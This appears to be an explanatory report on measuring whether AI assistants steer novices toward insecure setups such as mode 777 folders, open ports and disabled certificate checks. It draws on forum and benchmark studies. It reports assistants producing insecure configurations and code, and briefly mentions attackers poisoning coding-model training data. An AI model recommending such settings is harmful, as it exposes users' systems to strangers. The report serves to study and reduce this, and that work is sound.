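# Measuring whether AI assistants steer novices toward insecure system setups

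## What counts as an insecure setup

A computer system has an insecure setup when its settings give attackers more access than the system's task requires. Most of these settings are ordinary ones, such as who may write to a folder, which network connections a server accepts, and what a program may do in a cloud account. People with little technical training now ask AI assistants about them, using chatbots and coding tools that answer in words, commands or configuration files. Some hand the whole job to an agent, an assistant that also runs the commands and changes the files. An assistant can get the system running by widening a permission or switching off a protection. The user then has a working website or database, but often has no way to notice that strangers can also get into it.

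Measuring whether assistants steer people toward such setups requires some agreement on what an insecure setting is, whom it endangers and what "steer" means. A small failure familiar to anyone who has run a web server illustrates nearly all of these questions.

### A file that will not upload

In the LinuxQuestions forum thread *cloud server permissions what is right*, someone had built a web form for students to upload files. The form did not work when the site's main folder was set to mode 750. With 755, the upload went through, but PHP, the software behind the form, could not write the file to its target folder and reported "permission denied". With 777, the file reached the target folder.

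The numbers are file modes. Linux gives every file and folder an owner and a group, and it sorts accounts into three classes: the owner, the other members of the group, and everyone else. Each class can have three permissions. According to GNU's *Structure of File Mode Bits*, a page from the manual for the standard Linux command-line tools, "read" on a folder means listing its contents, "write" means creating and removing files in it, and "execute" means accessing the files inside. GNU's *Numeric Modes* gives their values as 4 for read, 2 for write and 1 for execute, and each digit of the mode is the sum of the permissions granted to one class. A 7 therefore grants all three permissions, a 5 grants read and execute, and a 0 grants none.

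| Folder mode | Owner | Group | Everyone else | What an account in "everyone else" can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 7 | 5 | 0 | Nothing |
| 755 | 7 | 5 | 5 | List the folder and reach its files, but not save a new one |
| 777 | 7 | 7 | 7 | Save, rename and delete files |

The digits do not reveal which class the web server belongs to. The server program runs under an account of its own, www-data on Ubuntu, and WordPress' *Changing File Permissions*, a help page for users of that website software, points out that this is most likely not the account with which the site's owner logs in. So the server usually lands in "everyone else", and only the last digit counts for it. That would account for all three of the poster's results. (The change to 777 must also have reached the upload folder further down, since write permission on a folder covers only that folder.)

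Access controls have long been hard to read in this way. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder warned that users will make errors if they must translate their protection needs into a radically different specification language. The poster wanted a form to save files in one place, but chmod, the command that changes modes, takes three digits, one for each of three classes of accounts.

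Mode 777 opens the folder to every account on the machine, though not by itself to the internet. On a typical server, these include the accounts of other programs and perhaps other websites. Each account can add files to the folder and, according to GNU, delete everything in it unless a special flag, the sticky bit, limits deletion to owners. An attacker who has hijacked any one of these programs can plant a script in the upload folder and, if the web server runs scripts from there, have the server execute it. WordPress describes the worst outcome as complete control of the site, including the database password.

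On shared hosting, one machine holds the sites of many customers, so the other accounts belong to strangers. *How to Restrict WordPress File Permissions*, by Wordfence, a company that sells WordPress security, describes an attacker who breaks into one site, searches the neighbours' folders for files that every account can read, uses them to get into a database, and creates an administrator account. The attack needs only read permission, which a last digit of 4 grants. WordPress calls it a hazard to leave a site's main configuration file at mode 644, but a researcher who searched answers only for "777" would miss advice to do so.

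The narrow fix is to change the owner and keep the permissions strict. In a similar case on DigitalOcean's forum, elgaliamine could upload images to an online shop only with mode 777, and the reply was to make www-data the owner of the web files. The first digit of the mode then applies to the server, so 755 is enough. Changing the owner of only the upload folder is narrower still, because a web server that owns the whole site can also rewrite the site's code. Alternatively, the folder can keep its owner and be assigned to a group that includes the server, with mode 775. Some hosts run PHP under the customer's own account. On those hosts, WordPress advises, 755 works without changes and no folder should ever have 777, not even one for uploads. These fixes confine the new access to one account and one folder, but a form that accepts scripts is still a security hole.

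Raising the digits of a folder's mode until the error stops goes wrong when the fault lies in the folder's ownership, although the method looks cautious and WordPress recommends it. The WordPress help page has a section on the dangers of 777, but it also lists eight modes to try first and says that readers "may now try 777" if none of them works. The second mode on the list, 747, already gives full access to everyone outside the group.

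For security advice, a novice is a user who cannot judge the security consequences of a command or setting without help, whatever their other skills. The LinuxQuestions poster was a novice in this sense, able to build a working form and change a mode but unsure whether every folder needs different permissions. Job titles are a poor guide to who is a novice. A data scientist with ten years of Python may be a novice about cloud permissions, while a hobbyist who has run a home server since school may not be. Even people who ask about security have trouble with permissions. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (2025) examines Stack Exchange questions about hardening, the practice of making a system's settings stricter. Of the posts it studied, 73 (23.1%) were about weighing up options, and uncertainty in those decisions was greatest about permissions.

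### Other shortcuts

Fixes that remove an error by widening access are common throughout system administration. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks the risks to web applications, published a 2025 description of "security misconfiguration", reproduced on myctrl.tools, that lists unnecessary ports, services, accounts and privileges, along with badly configured cloud permissions. Five shortcuts are common enough to describe here, but a few terms need defining first. A firewall decides which network connections reach a machine, and a port is the numbered entrance that one service uses. A certificate is a file that a server uses to prove its identity at the start of an encrypted connection. A cloud role is a bundle of permissions that a program or person uses in a rented data centre. A container is a packaged program that the operating system keeps separate from the rest of the machine, which is called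 the host.

| Shortcut | Trouble it removes | What it opens | Narrower repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall switched off | Connections never reach the new service | Every service on the machine that accepts connections, including forgotten ones | Open the one port the service needs |
| Database open to the internet | An app on another machine cannot connect | The login to anyone who cares to guess, or the data itself if there is no password | Accept connections from the app's address only |
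| Certificate checking disabled | The program rejects the other side's certificate | The traffic to anyone on the route who poses as the other side | Install or renew the right certificate |
| Cloud role allowed to do everything | The cloud provider refuses an action | The whole account to whoever steals the program's key | Allow the named actions on the named resources |
| Container run with full privileges | The operating system refuses an operation inside the container | The host to whoever breaks into the container | Add the one missing privilege |

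*KubeCap* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines. According to the paper, developers often grant containers excessive privileges to avoid complex permission debugging, which is the upload problem at a larger scale. An attacker inside such a container may break out to the host and, in some cases, take over the whole cluster. Linux divides the administrator's power into units called capabilities. Of 150 open-source projects, 74.67% did not set capabilities at all and so kept the container software's defaults, while 19.33% followed the strict practice of dropping them all.

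Those defaults are much milder than full privileges, but they are still too broad. The team's tool identified which capabilities each program needed in ten projects and cut the granted set by 54.97% on average. The maintainers of these projects are presumably not novices, so a loose setting in a novice's system is not necessarily the assistant's fault.

### Least privilege and secure defaults

The narrower repairs all apply the rule of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access its task needs. NIST, the US standards agency, sets the limit in its glossary entry *least privilege* at "the minimum necessary to accomplish assigned tasks". ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, adds a time limit in its *Secure by Design and Default Playbook* (2026), which says users and programs should receive higher privileges only when they need them and for the shortest feasible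 duration. The reason for the rule, as Saltzer and Schroeder put it, is that it limits the damage an accident or error can do. Liu and colleagues make the rule measurable by using the gap between the capabilities a program requires and those it holds.

A secure default applies the same idea to a product as delivered. ENISA defines it as the most secure configuration reasonably possible, which should give users baseline security without requiring technical expertise and should be weakened only by a deliberate act. The EU is making this law through the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to sell digital products with "a secure by default configuration", except under some agreements with business users. Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions* (2025) reproduces the Act's requirements. In the US, NSA and CISA (2023) also told software manufacturers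 to reduce common misconfigurations through secure defaults.

A secure default protects novices only until they change it. Pasting a command from a chat window is technically a deliberate change, but a novice may not know what protection the command removes. ENISA says products should warn users clearly when they weaken security and offer a one-click way to undo the change. When chmod loosens a file's permissions, it gives no warning and offers no one-click undo.

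Nothing later draws attention to the change either. Saltzer and Schroeder explained why in their argument for "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake that refuses too much is noticed quickly because something stops working, whereas one that allows too much may go unnoticed in normal use. The forum poster got an error message with permissions set to 755 and none at 777. Developers can give an assistant standing instructions to prefer safe defaults and follow least privilege. OpenSSF (2025), an industry foundation for the security of open-source software, publishes sample instructions, but a person who has never heard of least privilege is unlikely to look for them.

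### The same setting on two machines

A setting can grant too much access without putting anyone in danger. For example, a student's virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a laptop, might have no outside network connection and hold only exercises. Mode 777 breaks least privilege there just as it does on a public web server, but no attacker can exploit it. Disabling certificate checking does little harm during a five-minute test against a server on the same desk, but it is reckless in a program that sends payments. A firewall matters less on a machine that no outside connection can reach than on a cloud server with a public address.

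Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. They treated a violation as a symptom of potential trouble and said the designer should check that the trouble is covered or unimportant. A novice cannot make that check, and the assistant may be unable to either, because a question about a failed upload need not mention where the machine is or who else uses it. A student who learns to use 777 on a practice laptop can also later use it on a rented server. Someone grading an answer can therefore tell from the command and the task that it grants too much access, but needs facts about the machine to tell whether it exposes anybody.

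### From the answer to the exposed machine

Researchers can measure three things: what the answer tells the user to do (the recommendation), whether the user applies it (uptake), and whether a machine ends up with the setting in a place where an attacker can reach it (an exposed system). Grading answers provides evidence about recommendations. One such measure is finding density, the number of rule violations a checking program reports per resource in a configuration file. To measure uptake, researchers have to watch people at work. They can find exposed systems by scanning the internet or inspecting real projects.

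Recommendation, uptake and exposure can differ widely. Suppose 100 people ask about the failed upload and the assistant tells 40 of them to use 777. Twenty run the command. Fifteen of those are on isolated practice machines or undo the change later, which leaves five exposed folders. A study of answers would report an insecure rate of 40%. A scan would find the five folders among others that came from help pages or old forum advice, probably with no way to tell which were which. With an agent, recommendation and uptake are nearly the same, because the agent runs its own command unless the user has to approve it first.

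### Two senses of "steer"

The claim that assistants steer novices toward insecure setups can mean that a large share of the assistants' answers recommend insecure settings, or that novices end up with a worse result than they would have reached without an assistant. Either can be true without the other, because the second also depends on whether the novice would otherwise have read a help page, searched a forum, asked a friend or given up. If the novice would otherwise have used the WordPress list of modes, an assistant that recommends 777 in three answers out of ten might still be an improvement. An assistant that errs in only one answer out of twenty might do harm if it helps people put servers online that they would otherwise have abandoned half-built.

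Grading an assistant's answers is enough to measure how much of its advice is insecure. Testing whether it steers novices toward insecure setups requires a second group of novices who work without it, and a decision about what they may consult instead. Neil Perry and colleagues ran such a comparison with programmers in 2022. OpenSSF quotes their finding that participants with access to an assistant were "significantly more likely to write an insecure solution". However, the participants solved programming problems and did not configure servers or cloud accounts, and the assistant was far weaker than those of 2026.

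## How insecure advice spread through forums

Before people asked AI assistants about setup problems, many searched the web for the error message and copied whatever fix made it go away. Programmers often copied from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site where readers vote on posts and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. Many researchers suspect that assistants learned insecure practices from such sites, because language models are trained on public text.

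Most of the research concerns programmers and encryption code rather than novices and file permissions. The closest overlap with novices' setup problems is the shortcut of disabling certificate checks so that a connection goes through.

### From a post to 196,403 apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched a March 2016 copy of all Stack Overflow posts and found 3,834 distinct snippets (short pieces of code) in Android posts that used a security library. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They labelled a snippet insecure only if it was clearly so, for example because it used an obsolete cipher, had an encryption key written into the code or accepted any certificate. Code that only fell short of best practice counted as secure, as did code whose safety depended on a value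 the developer still had to supply. Even by these lenient rules, 420 of the 1,360 answer snippets were insecure.

The team then trained a classifier on the labelled snippets. The classifier looked only at the words and symbols in a snippet and did not analyse what the code did. In the best of five test rounds, it was right about 90% of the time and caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets. Across the full set, it marked 1,161 snippets, or 30%, as insecure.

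Finding these snippets inside apps was harder, because apps on Google Play are compiled and forum snippets are often fragments. The team converted both into a common form and built a graph for each block of code, showing which instructions depend on which data. A snippet counted as present if the app had nearly the same graphs (a similarity of at least 0.91), the same calls to security libraries, and the same fixed values, such as cipher names and keys. This method would still detect a copy whose lines had been reordered, but would miss one whose key had been changed.

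Of 1,305,820 free apps, 200,672 (15.4%) contained at least one of the security-related snippets, and 196,403 (15.0%) contained an insecure one.

Most of that total comes from a single snippet, which replaces the component that checks a server's certificate with an empty one that accepts any certificate. It appeared in 180,388 apps, while all the other insecure snippets together appeared in 43,941, or 3.4%. The evidence of copying is also weakest for this snippet. Empty code has no graph to compare, so the team matched it by the names of the empty methods. This reliably finds apps that skip the certificate check, but any developer who silenced a certificate error in the usual way would have written much the same lines, even without visiting Stack Overflow.

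Matching snippets from questions appeared in 198,347 apps, while those from answers appeared in only 40,786. People who ask for help usually paste code they already have, so some of it probably existed elsewhere first. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that both Stack Overflow and the apps could have got the code from a third site. They consider Stack Overflow the likely source because developers rely on it heavily and because snippets with more views turned up in more apps. The study is strong evidence that about one free app in seven contained insecure code of a kind found on the forum, but much weaker evidence that the code came from bad answers.

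### What the votes rewarded

Forum readers can vote an answer down, comment on it or prefer authors with a good record. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested whether votes, comments or author reputation helped identify the secure answers. They took Java answers from 2008 to 2017, kept code that appeared on the site at least twice in similar form, and labelled it by hand using the 2017 study's criteria. They found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones (45%). Among answers about encrypted connections, 355 of 505 (70%) were insecure.

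A rank-based test found no significant difference in score between insecure and secure answers (p = 0.97). Insecure answers had a higher average score, 14 against 5, but a few very popular posts can produce such a gap. Votes were therefore almost no guide to security, though they did not favour insecure code. Insecure answers did have significantly more views and comments, but the authors rated these effects as negligible. Acceptance by the asker was no better a guide, since 239 of the 536 accepted answers were insecure, again 45%.

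Reputation was slightly more informative than the paper suggests. "Trusted users", those with at least 20,000 reputation points, wrote 208 of the answers. Of these, 71 (34%) were insecure, compared with 47% of other users' answers, by the paper's totals. (The paper's introduction gives different counts for trusted users, 26 of 72, but a similar share.) But one Android expert in the top 2% of the site by reputation posted nine insecure snippets, apparently without realising they were insecure.

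Insecure answers rarely came with warnings. The largest group of near-identical insecure answers had 32 copies of code that accepted any certificate, and askers had accepted 13 of them. One answer warned against using the code in a real product, six had comments about the vulnerability, and the other 25 had no warning. Warnings did not visibly stop people from copying insecure code. In the 2017 study, snippets with security warnings turned up in more apps than snippets without them, perhaps because popular code attracts both users and critics.

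The 2019 paper attributes the popularity of the insecure certificate code to its convenience. The code is short and makes the error disappear, whereas the secure version needs a proper certificate and more complicated logic. Mode 777 appeals to someone with a failed upload for the same reason. Forum users voting on answers also see no error message when the code is insecure.

### Changing what people read

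Counting copied code cannot show that a forum leads developers to write less secure code, since careless developers might prefer forums. In *You Get Where You're Looking for*, Acar, Backes and colleagues (2016) removed that choice by assigning developers to different sources of information. According to their magazine account of the experiment (Acar, Backes and colleagues, 2017), the 54 participants were mostly students and had taken an Android course or had at least a year's experience. They had 20 to 30 minutes for each of four tasks, such as storing a login or making a call button work. Each task had a secure and an insecure solution, and the instructions did not mention security.

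| Sources allowed | Working solutions | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 51% |
| Any website, plus two books | 29 | 19 | 66% |
| Two books only | 37 | 27 | 73% |
| Official Android documentation only | 21 | 18 | 86% |

The Stack Overflow group and the official-documentation group each produced 18 solutions that worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, compared with three in the documentation group, whose other attempts mostly failed. The percentages suggest that Stack Overflow made people write worse code, but it may have led people to insecure solutions where they would otherwise have had none that worked, while spoiling few that would have been secure. An assistant could likewise turn a novice's unfinished server into a working but insecure one. The groups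 were small, though, and the group using books did about as well as the Stack Overflow group on function and much better on security.

The reasons developers copy insecure code are less clear. When Bai, Akgul and Mazurek studied this in *A Qualitative Investigation of Insecure Code Propagation from Online Forums* (2019), they saw many plausible explanations but little or no empirical evidence. The earlier experiment suggests that time pressure is one reason. Participants who could choose any source visited more official pages than Stack Overflow pages, but they often pasted a snippet from Stack Overflow as the time limit approached. Participants also rarely thought about security. In 79% of all tasks, they did not mention it while thinking aloud. Professional programmers finished slightly more tasks than the others, but their solutions were no more secure.

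If people copy the code that is easiest to find, one remedy is to make secure code easier to find. Felix Fischer, who led the 2017 study, later worked on a version of the Stack Overflow interface that nudged users towards posts that were both relevant and secure. Developers who used it in a test wrote working code that was often more secure. In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security*, Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) then tried an intervention that developers would not notice. They first had 192 developers search for help with encryption tasks. There was a 22.8% chance that the top three results included a link to insecure Stack Overflow code, and a 9.2% chance that they included a link to secure code. The team then moved insecure pages down and complete, secure examples up, which cut the chance of an insecure link in the top three to almost zero.

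In a second study, 218 developers wrote three short programs with the help of either the original or the modified search. Having the modified search did not by itself make their code significantly more secure, but participants who used it more than the median averaged 1.9 secure solutions out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who used it less. The modified ranking probably contributed to this difference, even if heavy searchers are also more diligent, because heavy searchers with the original ranking averaged only about 1.6.

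### Did assistants learn it from public text?

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025) write in *SOSecure* that coding tools can inherit security flaws from their open-source training data. This is plausible, though the evidence so far is circumstantial. A language model learns which text tends to follow which, so if the usual reply to a certificate error is code that accepts every certificate, the model will tend to produce that code.

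Some insecure advice comes from public configuration files. In infrastructure as code, text files describe servers, storage and access rights, and a tool sets them up automatically. People often start from a template that someone else has published. Marin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dangers of Public Serverless Repositories*, ran a scanner over 125,936 such templates, nearly all of them for Amazon's cloud. About 19% of the scanner's findings concerned permissions that allowed a cloud function to be run but did not specify which resource could use them. Another 13% concerned the use of Amazon's default encryption keys instead of the customer's own, which poses little risk. Checking by hand, the researchers also found eight templates, all missed by the scanner, that let web pages from any domain call the application.

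They also read the start-up commands that came with 1,374 components on Docker Hub, a public library of containers. In 47 cases, the command passed passwords or keys to the container in a way that exposes them to anyone who can inspect it. Only two commands gave the container full privileges, the most drastic shortcut. Assistants could therefore learn permissive setups from these examples, but if they often recommend full privileges, the frequency of that setting in published start-up commands is unlikely to be the reason. Forum replies to people stuck on an error might be a more important source.

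Supporters of the inheritance explanation can also point to similar faults in models from different companies, which train on overlapping public text. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn summarise earlier studies as consistently finding that every model tested often produced vulnerable code. But people also make such mistakes without copying them. In *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen*, Hallett, Patnaik and colleagues (2021) asked 138 developers to write code for storing a password. About 8% copied from Stack Overflow and a further 12% from other websites, yet 62% of all participants met none of the seven criteria for secure storage. The insecure solution is often the easiest one that works, so companies that train assistants to produce working code and satisfy users could end up rewarding it even if the public text contained no such faults.

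*Just another copy and paste?* (Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams, 2024) is the most direct comparison of forum and assistant. The researchers gave ChatGPT security-related Java questions from Stack Overflow and ran a code scanner on 108 pairs of snippets, one from the forum and one from ChatGPT. The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0613, is several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how secure today's assistants are.

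The scanner reported 248 vulnerabilities in ChatGPT's code and 302 in the forum's. The paper's conclusion has this the wrong way round. The difference is statistically significant if every vulnerability counts as a separate observation (p = 0.02), but not if the snippets are compared pair by pair (p = 0.25). The pairwise test suits the data better because one forum snippet contained 24 of the vulnerabilities. The scanner flagged at least one vulnerability in 87 ChatGPT snippets and 83 forum snippets. Some of the reported problems, such as code that can never run, would not help an attacker.

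The most common faults were the same in both sources, in the same order: weak cryptography, then resources that the program fails to release properly, then passwords or keys written into the code. That fits the inheritance explanation, although only 25% of the specific vulnerabilities overlapped. The similarity could also arise because both sources were answering the same questions, and answers to a question about hashing are likely to contain hashing mistakes. The prompts also contained the full text of each question, presumably with any code the asker had pasted. In the 2017 study, the classifier had marked 30% of the snippets in Android questions as insecure. ChatGPT may therefore have built on insecure code in the prompt rather than reproducing it from training data. Hamer and colleagues ask why the sources differ at all if models train on sites like Stack Overflow. They suggest that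 compressing many answers into one model may remove some vulnerabilities, but they did not test this.

None of these studies varies the training data, so none can settle whether models pick up insecure habits from public text. Researchers could test this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes the insecure answers and permissive templates, then asking both the same questions. Hamer and colleagues mention as a known problem that attackers can corrupt a coding model by planting bad examples in its training data. This makes it more plausible that models learn insecure habits from public text, but it does not show how many everyday faults arise that way. Cleaning up public templates would help if models copy them, but would do much less if the habits come from training that rewards code that runs.

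### One private answer instead of a public thread

In The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), Stack Overflow's community manager Josh Heyer urged programmers to read the full answer, the other answers and any warnings from earlier readers before applying a solution. Someone who asks an assistant gets one answer, without other answers or readers' comments to compare it with. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn point out that forum users can correct an answer years later, whereas a model produces its answer once, for one person, with no built-in way for others to check it. Nobody else will see the mistake if the model tells a novice to switch off the firewall.

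Private conversations with an assistant lack the public warnings found on forums, but those warnings gave novices limited protection. Of the 32 copies of the certificate code, 25 had no warning, and a novice may not understand a warning when there is one. A private conversation also has advantages. The user can describe the machine and ask what a command does before running it. The provider can change the answers for everyone by updating the model, much as the search experiment improved what developers saw without requiring them to do anything.

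An assistant can also use the forum's corrections. After a model writes code, the SOSecure system finds Stack Overflow answers with similar code and security-related comments, then asks the model to review its code using them. With gpt-4o-mini, another old model, this fixed 71.7% of the vulnerabilities in one test set, compared with 49.1% for a plain request to look for security flaws and 60.4% for a request that named and described the type of weakness. On code from real conversations the gap was much larger, 96.7% against 37.5%, but 188 of those 240 samples had the same type of weakness.

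The retrieved comments did not always contain the correction. In one example, the comment called a debugging mode "extremely useful", but the model still turned the mode off. Some of the benefit may therefore come from giving the model related material, even when that material doesn't include the fix. The system still depends on people continuing to post warnings in public, and Mukherjee and Hellendoorn report that developer forum use has dropped substantially as people have turned to language models.

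The move to private answers also makes bad advice harder to study. Fischer's team could download 29 million posts and see what people had asked and been told. Some conversations with assistants are public, such as the million in LMSYS-Chat-1M, the source of SOSecure's real-world samples, but most stay private. Researchers therefore usually have to write the questions themselves, and a novice might have worded them differently.

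## How the wording of a question changes the advice

Suppose someone keeps family photos on a small server at home and wants to see them on a phone while travelling. The router, which connects the home to the internet, blocks connections from outside. The owner could set up a VPN, an encrypted private connection that only chosen devices can join, or configure the router to forward every incoming connection to the server. Forwarding would let anyone on the internet reach the login page and anything else running on the server. Researchers testing which option an assistant recommends could word the question in at least four ways.

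| Wording | Example | What an insecure answer would show |
|---|---|---|
| Function-only | "My photo server works at home. How do I open it on my phone when I'm out?" | The assistant chose the insecure setting itself |
| Prescriptive, secure | "How do I securely reach my photo server from outside?" | The assistant did not deliver the protection the user wanted |
| Prescriptive, insecure | "How do I open all ports on my router so my phone can reach my photo server?" | The assistant followed the user's instruction |
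| Vague, with a pasted error | "photos dont load when im out, says connection timed out, pls help" | The assistant chose an insecure fix or misread the problem |

In a function-only prompt, the user describes what should work and does not mention security. If the assistant recommends opening every port, it made that choice itself, so this wording gives the most direct evidence of steering. In a prescriptive prompt, the user asks for a secure or an insecure setting, for example by asking how to open all ports. Because the user has already chosen the setting, the answer is poor evidence of what the assistant would have recommended by itself, but a grader can still check whether the assistant warned the user or suggested a VPN.

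Averaging over prompts that ask for insecure settings and prompts that don't can mislead. If half the prompts in a test ask for insecure settings, an assistant that does what it is asked will give insecure advice at least 50% of the time, even if it never suggests such a setting on its own.

Asking for security in the prompt tests whether the assistant can provide a safe method. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why AI-written code can fail a security test: the model could not build the protection (a capability failure), or it did not infer that the task required it (a specification failure). An insecure answer to the function-only photo question could be either. If the same assistant recommends a VPN as soon as the owner adds the word "securely", it was a specification failure.

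The vague message is probably the closest to what a novice would type, but its results are the hardest to interpret. It leaves out what the server runs, includes an error and sounds inexperienced. If it drew more insecure answers than the function-only question, researchers would not know which difference was responsible. They would need versions that change one thing at a time.

### What real users ask

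Researchers can check invented questions against collections of real conversations. In *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) searched WildChat, a dataset of 3.2 million chatbot conversations. They removed duplicates, non-English text and very long prompts, then used language models to decide by majority vote which of the remaining 1.7 million prompts concerned digital security or privacy. This left 14,727 prompts. On 500 prompts the researchers had labelled by hand, 98% of those selected by this method were relevant, and it found 86% of all the relevant prompts.

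Each prompt belonged to one or more of nine categories. The largest were network and system security (4,847 prompts), application and data security (4,552), and system compromise and exploitation (3,147). The others covered accounts, privacy, scams, new technologies, platform rules and harassment.

Kim and colleagues then read 50 prompts from each category. A third of these 450 prompts were requests for general knowledge, many of them exam questions. Only 53 were requests for some defensive action, and about 20 of those were about how to put a protection in place, such as blocking internet access for every program but one. These shares do not apply to the whole dataset, because each category contributed 50 prompts regardless of its size.

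The function-only photo question would probably have been excluded from the sample, because Kim and colleagues removed general technical questions that expressed no security concern. That makes sense in a study of security questions, but it leaves out people who are about to change a security setting without realising it. WildChat's users also reached the chatbot through Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so they probably know more about technology than most people.

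The team picked 270 prompts that asked for advice and put each one to five models ten times. Three models scored the replies from 1 to 10 against a checklist of points that a good answer should cover. The leading commercial models usually answered security questions well. GPT 5.5 averaged at least 7, which counts as good, on 98% of prompts, Gemini 3.1 on 94%, and Claude Opus 4.7 on 91%. Llama 4, a smaller model that anyone can download, did so on 47%.

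Answers also vary when the wording stays the same. In two replies to a question about recommended Linux permissions, Gemini 3.1 gave the usual defaults of 755 for folders and 644 for files, but only one reply added the stricter 700 and 600 for private data. Both replies scored 9 or higher. Researchers who ask an assistant each version of the photo question only once could mistake this variation for an effect of the wording.

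### Vague and incomplete questions

Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?*, tested whether badly written requests lead to less secure code. They wrote each of 165 small programming tasks at four levels of "normativity", which is high when the goal is clear, the information is complete and the requirements do not contradict each other. The best version reads like an expert engineer's specification. The worst, meant to resemble a programming novice's request, gives only a broad aim without technical details and sometimes contradicts itself. None of the four versions includes security instructions. The study varied how the prompts were written and did not test how assistants respond to users who say they are beginners.

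Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote a Python function for each prompt. An automated system compared the code with an expert checklist for the relevant type of weakness. It counted the code as vulnerable if it detected a flaw with more than 90% confidence. The researchers left out code that did not work.

| Share of working code with a flaw | Expert style | Intermediate | Junior | Novice style |
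|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 13.6% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 49.8% |
| Handling of errors and unusual conditions | 23.1% | 26.9% | 32.7% | 58.6% |
| Protection mechanisms, such as encryption | 31.9% | 32.4% | 35.5% | 38.0% |
| Injection (user input that runs as a command) | 31.3% | 32.6% | 27.1% | 30.8% |
| Simple average of all eight categories | 18.6% | 21.3% | 23.0% | 33.8% |

Most of the average increase comes at the last step, from junior to novice style. Injection flaws did not follow the pattern, and Wang and colleagues suggest this is because clear instructions lead models to the most direct solution, which for these tasks is to paste the user's text into a command. Paraphrased versions of the prompts produced similar rates, so the missing content probably mattered more than the choice of words.

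But some of that missing content directly concerns security. Wang and colleagues define junior-style prompts as omitting input checks and error handling, which the better prompts presumably include. An expert-style prompt may therefore ask for error handling, while the response to the novice-style version is marked as flawed for lacking it. An access-control task is also hard to describe completely without stating who may do what. The steep rises in these two categories probably depend partly on whether the user mentioned the protection, which would make them specification failures.

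Novices can supply facts that matter for security without knowing anything about security. For example, someone who wants access to their photos might write that only two phones need it. They are just describing the task, but that detail is a reason to recommend a VPN.

The evidence on smaller changes of wording is weaker. *The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) removed one phrase at a time from 150 programming prompts and gave the shortened prompts to three open models. Most removals made little difference. In Python, where flaws were most common, the scanner CodeQL flagged 45.5% of one model's programs after removals, compared with 40.7% for the original prompts. The flagged share was much higher when the phrase came from a later sentence, reaching 100% for the sixth sentence in two models. But only long prompts have a sixth sentence, and long prompts may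 describe riskier programs. The paper compared these removals with removals elsewhere in the dataset, not with the same long prompts left intact.

### Asking for security

If assistants often leave out a protection because nobody mentioned it, asking for security should help. Four studies tested this with requests that ranged from general to very specific.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the most general security reminder in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, telling coding agents to "follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities". Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, also asked for best practices but added an instruction to guard against integer overflow, an error in which a number outgrows the space reserved for it. In the older *Ocassionally Secure*, Elgedawy, Gautam and colleagues (2024) posed as a web developer who sometimes added that writing secure code was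 "very important to me". With that persona, they also gave hints for particular tasks, such as hashing passwords. Farinha used tasks from *BaxBench* (2025), a test in which models write the server side of web applications. The most specific reminder in *BaxBench* lists the weaknesses that the test will look for.

| Study | Tasks | Models | Grader | Without the request | With the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
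| Blain and Noiseux | 50 short programs, about a third in C | Five, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Their own company's tool | 64.8% vulnerable | 60.8% vulnerable |
| Zhao and colleagues | 186 features for existing Python projects | Agent using Claude 4 Sonnet | Human-written tests | Not tested | 79.3% of working solutions insecure |
| Elgedawy and colleagues | 9 parts of an online shop | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Gemini in late 2023 | Researchers by hand, then CodeQL | 69 flaws by hand, 21 by CodeQL | 56 flaws by hand, 20 by CodeQL |
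| Farinha | 28 web applications | Claude Opus 4.5 | Functional tests and real attacks | 35% of working solutions insecure | 15% of working solutions insecure |

Zhao and colleagues included the reminder in all their main runs, so their result shows that it was not enough but cannot show whether it helped. They also tried naming the relevant weakness for each task, much as the *BaxBench* reminder does. The secure share of working solutions rose only from 21% to 27%, whereas in Farinha's test it rose from 65% to 85%.

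The tasks probably explain much of this gap. Zhao and colleagues chose features that human developers had at first built insecurely, in projects that averaged more than 200,000 lines of code. An agent working on these features has to work out how the danger arises in someone else's program, while a model in *BaxBench* writes a new program from a written description. Farinha also used a newer model. The estimate is rough because it comes from 28 tasks with one attempt at each. The published *BaxBench* results for the same model show a smaller gain, from 56.1% to 68.6% of all tasks solved correctly and securely.

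In Blain and Noiseux's test, the request helped modestly with passwords and encryption but hardly at all with memory handling. The change ranged from 12 points better to 2 points worse across models, and some of that spread is likely chance because each model was given only 50 prompts. The results also depend heavily on the grading tool, which is made by a company Blain and Noiseux founded. It flagged 64.8% of the original programs, while two common scanners together flagged 7.6%. The tool can prove that some number triggers an overflow, which ordinary scanners do not attempt, but 72 of its 162 findings rested on pattern matching without such a proof.

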